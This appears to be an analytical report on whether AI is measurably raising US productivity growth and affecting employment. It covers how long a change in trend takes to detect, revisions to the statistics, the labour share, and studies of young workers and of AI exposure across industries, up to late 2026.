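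The assumption of a known trend matters more, because the 1.5% average for 2007–2019 comes from only 48 noisy quarters. When the calculation includes the uncertainty in that average, no number of new quarters gives an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point rise, and reaching that chance for a two-point rise takes about 12 quarters instead of 10.

Quarterly growth rates aren't fully independent either. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter, growth looks too fast in that quarter and too slow in the next, so such errors mostly cancel over a long period, which can speed up detection. Recessions and recoveries can slow it down by pushing productivity growth in one direction for several quarters in a row.

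AI's effect would probably build up gradually. If its contribution to annual growth started at zero and rose by half a percentage point each year, the change would take about 21 quarters to detect. By then, annual growth would already be 2.6 points higher.

The acceleration since the end of 2019 narrowly fails the test. Over 27 quarters, average growth has been 0.7 percentage points above the old trend, and it would have to be more than 0.8 points above to count as a change. But a real rise of 0.7 points would have had only about a 42% chance of passing the test by now, so the failure is weak evidence that growth hasn't changed.

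### How long economists took to notice the last boom

In the mid-1990s, US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the long-run forecasts that economists published each January or February.

| Forecast of long-run growth | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
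| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| President's Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Two of the three forecasts had barely moved by early 1999, and then all three jumped in 2000. This timing roughly matches the detection formula. With a noise of 2.5 points, a rise of 1.5 points takes 17 quarters to detect, which, counted from the start of 1996, runs to early 2000.

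Economists were just as slow to recognize the fall in productivity growth around 1973. The Council of Economic Advisers, which had forecast 2.8% in 1970, did not cut its estimate to 1.5% until 1979.

A simple rule reproduces these forecasts very well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend growth 11.5% of the way toward actual growth. After a permanent change in growth, the estimate takes almost six years, or about 2,100 days, to move halfway to the new trend. Adjusting slowly is sensible when most surprises are temporary. But if growth suddenly jumped by eight percentage points, the rule would raise the estimate by only 0.9 points in the first year. Forecasters would presumably abandon the rule then, but nobody knows how quickly.

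Kahn and Rich shortened the delay by adding data on consumption and pay. In standard growth theory, output, pay and consumption, each measured per hour worked, grow at the same rate in the long run. If output rises temporarily, for example because firms work their staff harder, pay and consumption needn't rise too. If all three start growing faster together, the change is more likely to last.

Their model assumes that trend growth is either high (2.9%) or low (1.3%) and estimates the probability of each. They tested it on the data that economists would have had each August. With the August 1998 data, the probability of high growth rose clearly, and by August 1999 it was close to the estimate made with hindsight. The model's estimates place the change in 1997, so detecting it would have taken about two years. In the earlier paper, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough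 to establish that the trend had changed.

The model did worse when the boom ended. For about a year from mid-2005, its estimates suggested that growth might be slowing, but that signal disappeared after statisticians revised their pay figures upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the strong trend was continuing, though economists now usually date the end of the boom to 2004.

The method could also miss a boom caused by AI, because it relies on pay keeping up with output. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI raises GDP about three times as much as it raises the average wage. With pay lagging that far behind output, the model might classify the productivity gains as temporary.

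### Why the figures keep changing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of a quarter's productivity growth within 40 days of the quarter's end, a second about a month later, and a third about two months after that. According to its *Sources and footnotes for tables*, the third estimate differs from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time.

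Most revisions happen because the first estimate of output relies partly on projections, which statisticians later replace with data from surveys and tax records. Estimates of hours worked change much less. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8% and in June cut it to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported. In August the bureau raised it back to 0.8%. The estimate for hours stayed the same throughout, while the estimate for output growth went from 1.5% to 1.0% and back.

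Glaser and colleagues found that revisions continue for about five years, by which time the figure for a typical quarter has moved 1.6 points from the first estimate. Revisions lowered the average for 2000–2015 from 2.2% in the first estimates to 1.9% five years later. If they lower the latest figures too, some of the recent acceleration will disappear. The effect on the average since 2019 should be smaller, because the older quarters have already been revised several times.

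Statisticians also change what they count as output. In 2013 they began to treat research and development, films and books as investment, which raised measured productivity growth for 1994–2011 by 0.15 percentage points a year, according to *How Much is US Labor Productivity Revised?* (Meyer, Asher and colleagues, 2021). Under the J-curve hypothesis, statisticians now miss the work of reorganising firms around AI. If they one day counted that work as investment too, measured growth for the 2020s could be revised upward with no change in how people had worked.

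### The record to the third quarter of 2026

The latest productivity figures are preliminary estimates from 5 November 2026. The Tribune reports that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. Productivity grew 2.1% over the year, close to the average of 2.2% since the end of 2019.

The third-quarter figure for productivity growth will probably be revised upward. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter by 0.9 percentage points, and businesses outside farming produce about three quarters of GDP. If all the extra output came from them and hours worked stayed the same, productivity growth would be almost 5%. One such quarter would still prove little, since productivity growth reached 5.2% a year earlier and then fell back to 1.6% the following quarter.

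Growth of 2.2% is well above the rate for 2007–2019 but close to the 2.1% average since 1947. The United States may have entered an AI boom, or it may have recovered from an unusually weak decade. Manufacturing has contributed little to the improvement, since its productivity grew only 0.5% a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2026.

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, is 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, about half as much as productivity. People would expect the labour share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but it can also fall because prices rise faster than pay. According to the August estimates, businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% in the second quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose 2.7% and productivity rose 1.4%. The labour share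 therefore fell at an annual rate of about 5.3%, and three quarters of that fall was because prices rose faster than pay. Expensive energy could cause this even if AI had no effect.

### Is AI behind the faster growth?

In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI is already raising productivity (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

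Official estimates of productivity growth in 2025 are now about half a percentage point lower. Brynjolfsson also relied on a forecast that GDP had grown 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but nonfarm business output grew only 1.3%. He said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend. Productivity growth has averaged about 2.2% in the three quarters since, which is faster than in the 2010s but not a new acceleration.

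AI is only one possible cause of any acceleration in overall productivity. Chad Syverson, in the August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, points out that productivity growth accelerated from mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while investment in AI was still small. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration on its own, though it may be contributing now.

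Syverson then checked whether productivity growth increased most in the sectors that use AI most. For each sector, he calculated how much its contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, and compared that change with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment. Sectors that used AI more tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

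Retail is the main exception. Few retailers use AI, yet the sector's productivity growth sped up a great deal. Without retail, the relationship between AI use and faster productivity growth is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. But Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky, and with so few sectors it's easy to find a reason to drop one. Half of the later period also came before ChatGPT, so this comparison can't separate AI's effect from whatever else those sectors had in common.

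In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the economist Philip Luck answers the "technology optimists" by arguing that employers kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus go. Since 2022, hours worked have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth has been about the same. In the 1995–2000 boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to 5%.

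This comparison doesn't settle the matter by itself, because labour-saving technology would also let firms produce as much with fewer hours. Luck's second piece of evidence is more persuasive. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms work their people and machines. This measure grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%.

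Luck also tested the two explanations against each other across industries. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which became more productive. The measure of surplus workers did predict which industries cut hours, even when Luck accounted for AI exposure.

The industry data on productivity end in 2024, before AI agents could do much, so CSIS has good evidence that AI didn't start the acceleration but very little about 2026. CSIS attributes the acceleration to firms letting go of surplus workers from 2021, which they can do only once. Three years of slower growth in hours add up to about 4% of all hours. If productivity keeps growing above 2% for several more years, that explanation can't account for it.

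Luck estimates that the US government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if all the gains from slower growth in hours turn out to be temporary.

Together, the Anthropic Institute's inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI had by then raised total factor productivity by roughly 0.3%. That is less than 0.1 points a year since ChatGPT's release, or about a seventh of the 0.7-point acceleration. The inputs may be too low, but even three times the effect would explain less than half of the acceleration. If AI is adding 0.1 points a year, confirming it from national data alone would take almost a thousand years.

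### What has happened to jobs

The national figures show a weak job market without mass layoffs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, IBTimes UK reports. The labour force shrank by about a million people over the year, possibly because of retirements and lower immigration. This helps explain how unemployment stayed at 4% with so little hiring. Layoffs were steady at about 1.6 million in September. If AI is reducing employment, it's probably mainly because firms are advertising fewer jobs than they otherwise would.

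If employers hired fewer people because of AI, young people looking for their first job would notice first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) compares occupations that AI can affect a lot with those it can affect less, using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. The number of young software developers fell almost 20% from its peak.

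The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, which fits the idea that AI caused them. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began. Employers who cut back for those reasons might well have stopped hiring beginners in exposed occupations first.

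Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would barely affect the national unemployment rate. Suppose young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of US employment. A 13% fall in their employment would then eliminate about 425,000 jobs. If none of those people found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no such losses in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Earnings and hours changed by nearly the same amount whether or not workers and their employers had taken up chatbots, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

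These results are very precise, and because the study uses linked official records, it doesn't depend on what people remember about their pay. But the results only cover the period up to 2024, when most people used chatbots for small tasks. If time savings were only 3%, large effects on pay would have been surprising. An average across all workers can also hide a loss among a small group, such as people in their early twenties.

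In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the Budget Lab at Yale University (2025) calculated how many workers across the whole US job market would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs that existed when ChatGPT came out. It made the same calculation for the years after computers and the internet began to spread. After 33 months, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Part of that change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

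The Budget Lab's measure can't detect the pattern in the payroll data. If a company employs ten fewer developers aged 24 and ten more aged 40, its mix of occupations stays the same. The three studies are therefore compatible. By 2025, AI may have made it harder for some young Americans to start a career, while leaving pay, hours and the overall mix of jobs unchanged. None of the studies covers the agents of 2026, which can complete software tasks many times longer than those the models of 2024 could complete.

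### What each window predicts for now

The forecasts by Musk, Mostaque and Amodei have short windows, of up to about five years. Goldman Sachs's estimate has a middle window, of about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has a long one. The table gives a rough reading of what we should expect by late 2026 under each group of forecasts.

| Measure | Latest figure | Short windows | Middle windows | Long windows |
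|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth over the year | 2.1% | Rising fast, or about to | About 2% to 3% | About 1.5% to 2% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | Possibly 10% already | Close to normal | Close to normal |
| Labour share | 53.0%, a record low | Falling | Falling slightly | No clear effect of AI |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Down 13% by mid-2025, in relative terms | Falling fast | Starting to fall | Little change |

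The productivity figure is very useful for ruling out a boom that has already started, but for little else. Its noise is 2.5 points in a single quarter, and so 1.25 points in a yearly average. The next table uses this to show how well different trends would have predicted the past year's 2.1%, compared with an unchanged trend of 1.5%.

| Trend growth | Likelihood of a 2.1% year, compared with a 1.5% trend |
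|---|---|
| 2.2% | 1.1 times as high |
| 3.5% | 0.6 times as high |
| 9.5% | Less than a ten-millionth |

One year of 2.1% growth is no reason to give up the view that AI has raised trend growth to 3.5%, but it is a reason to give up the view that growth is already close to 10%, even if the real noise is much larger than assumed.

However, few of the short forecasts had the boom starting by now. Musk's first deadline and the most dramatic part of *AI 2027* both fall in 2027, and Mostaque's point of no return wouldn't appear in any of these statistics. Unemployment of 4% is evidence mainly against the early end of Amodei's range.

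The labour share is a poor test of the forecasts because it had been falling, with interruptions, since about 2000, and because prices can move it so much in a single quarter. The payroll evidence on young workers may be better for telling which window is right. If AI caused the decline in their employment, it was affecting hiring within three years of ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with the longest windows. If higher interest rates caused it, the decline doesn't support any window over the others. Newer data would help, because the effect of interest rates should fade as firms adjust, while AI's should grow as the models improve.

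The big banks do not expect a US economic boom in 2027. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports forecasts of 1.9% to 2.5% GDP growth that year, after about 2.6% in 2026. The banks expect AI investment to keep rising, but more slowly. David Mericle, Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, does not expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028.

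The banks' central forecasts agree closely, but that doesn't make growth outside their narrow range unlikely. Bank of America's economists warn that a collapse in AI investment could raise the risk of recession, while continued double-digit growth in investment could raise demand and inflation. Forecasters also took about four years to recognise the boom of the 1990s, so their agreement is weak evidence against a smaller acceleration being under way. Their forecasts for 2027 do conflict with Musk's, however. If GDP grows about 2% in the first half of that year, Musk's first forecast will have failed, but the result will provide almost no evidence about whether the transformation will take one decade or several.
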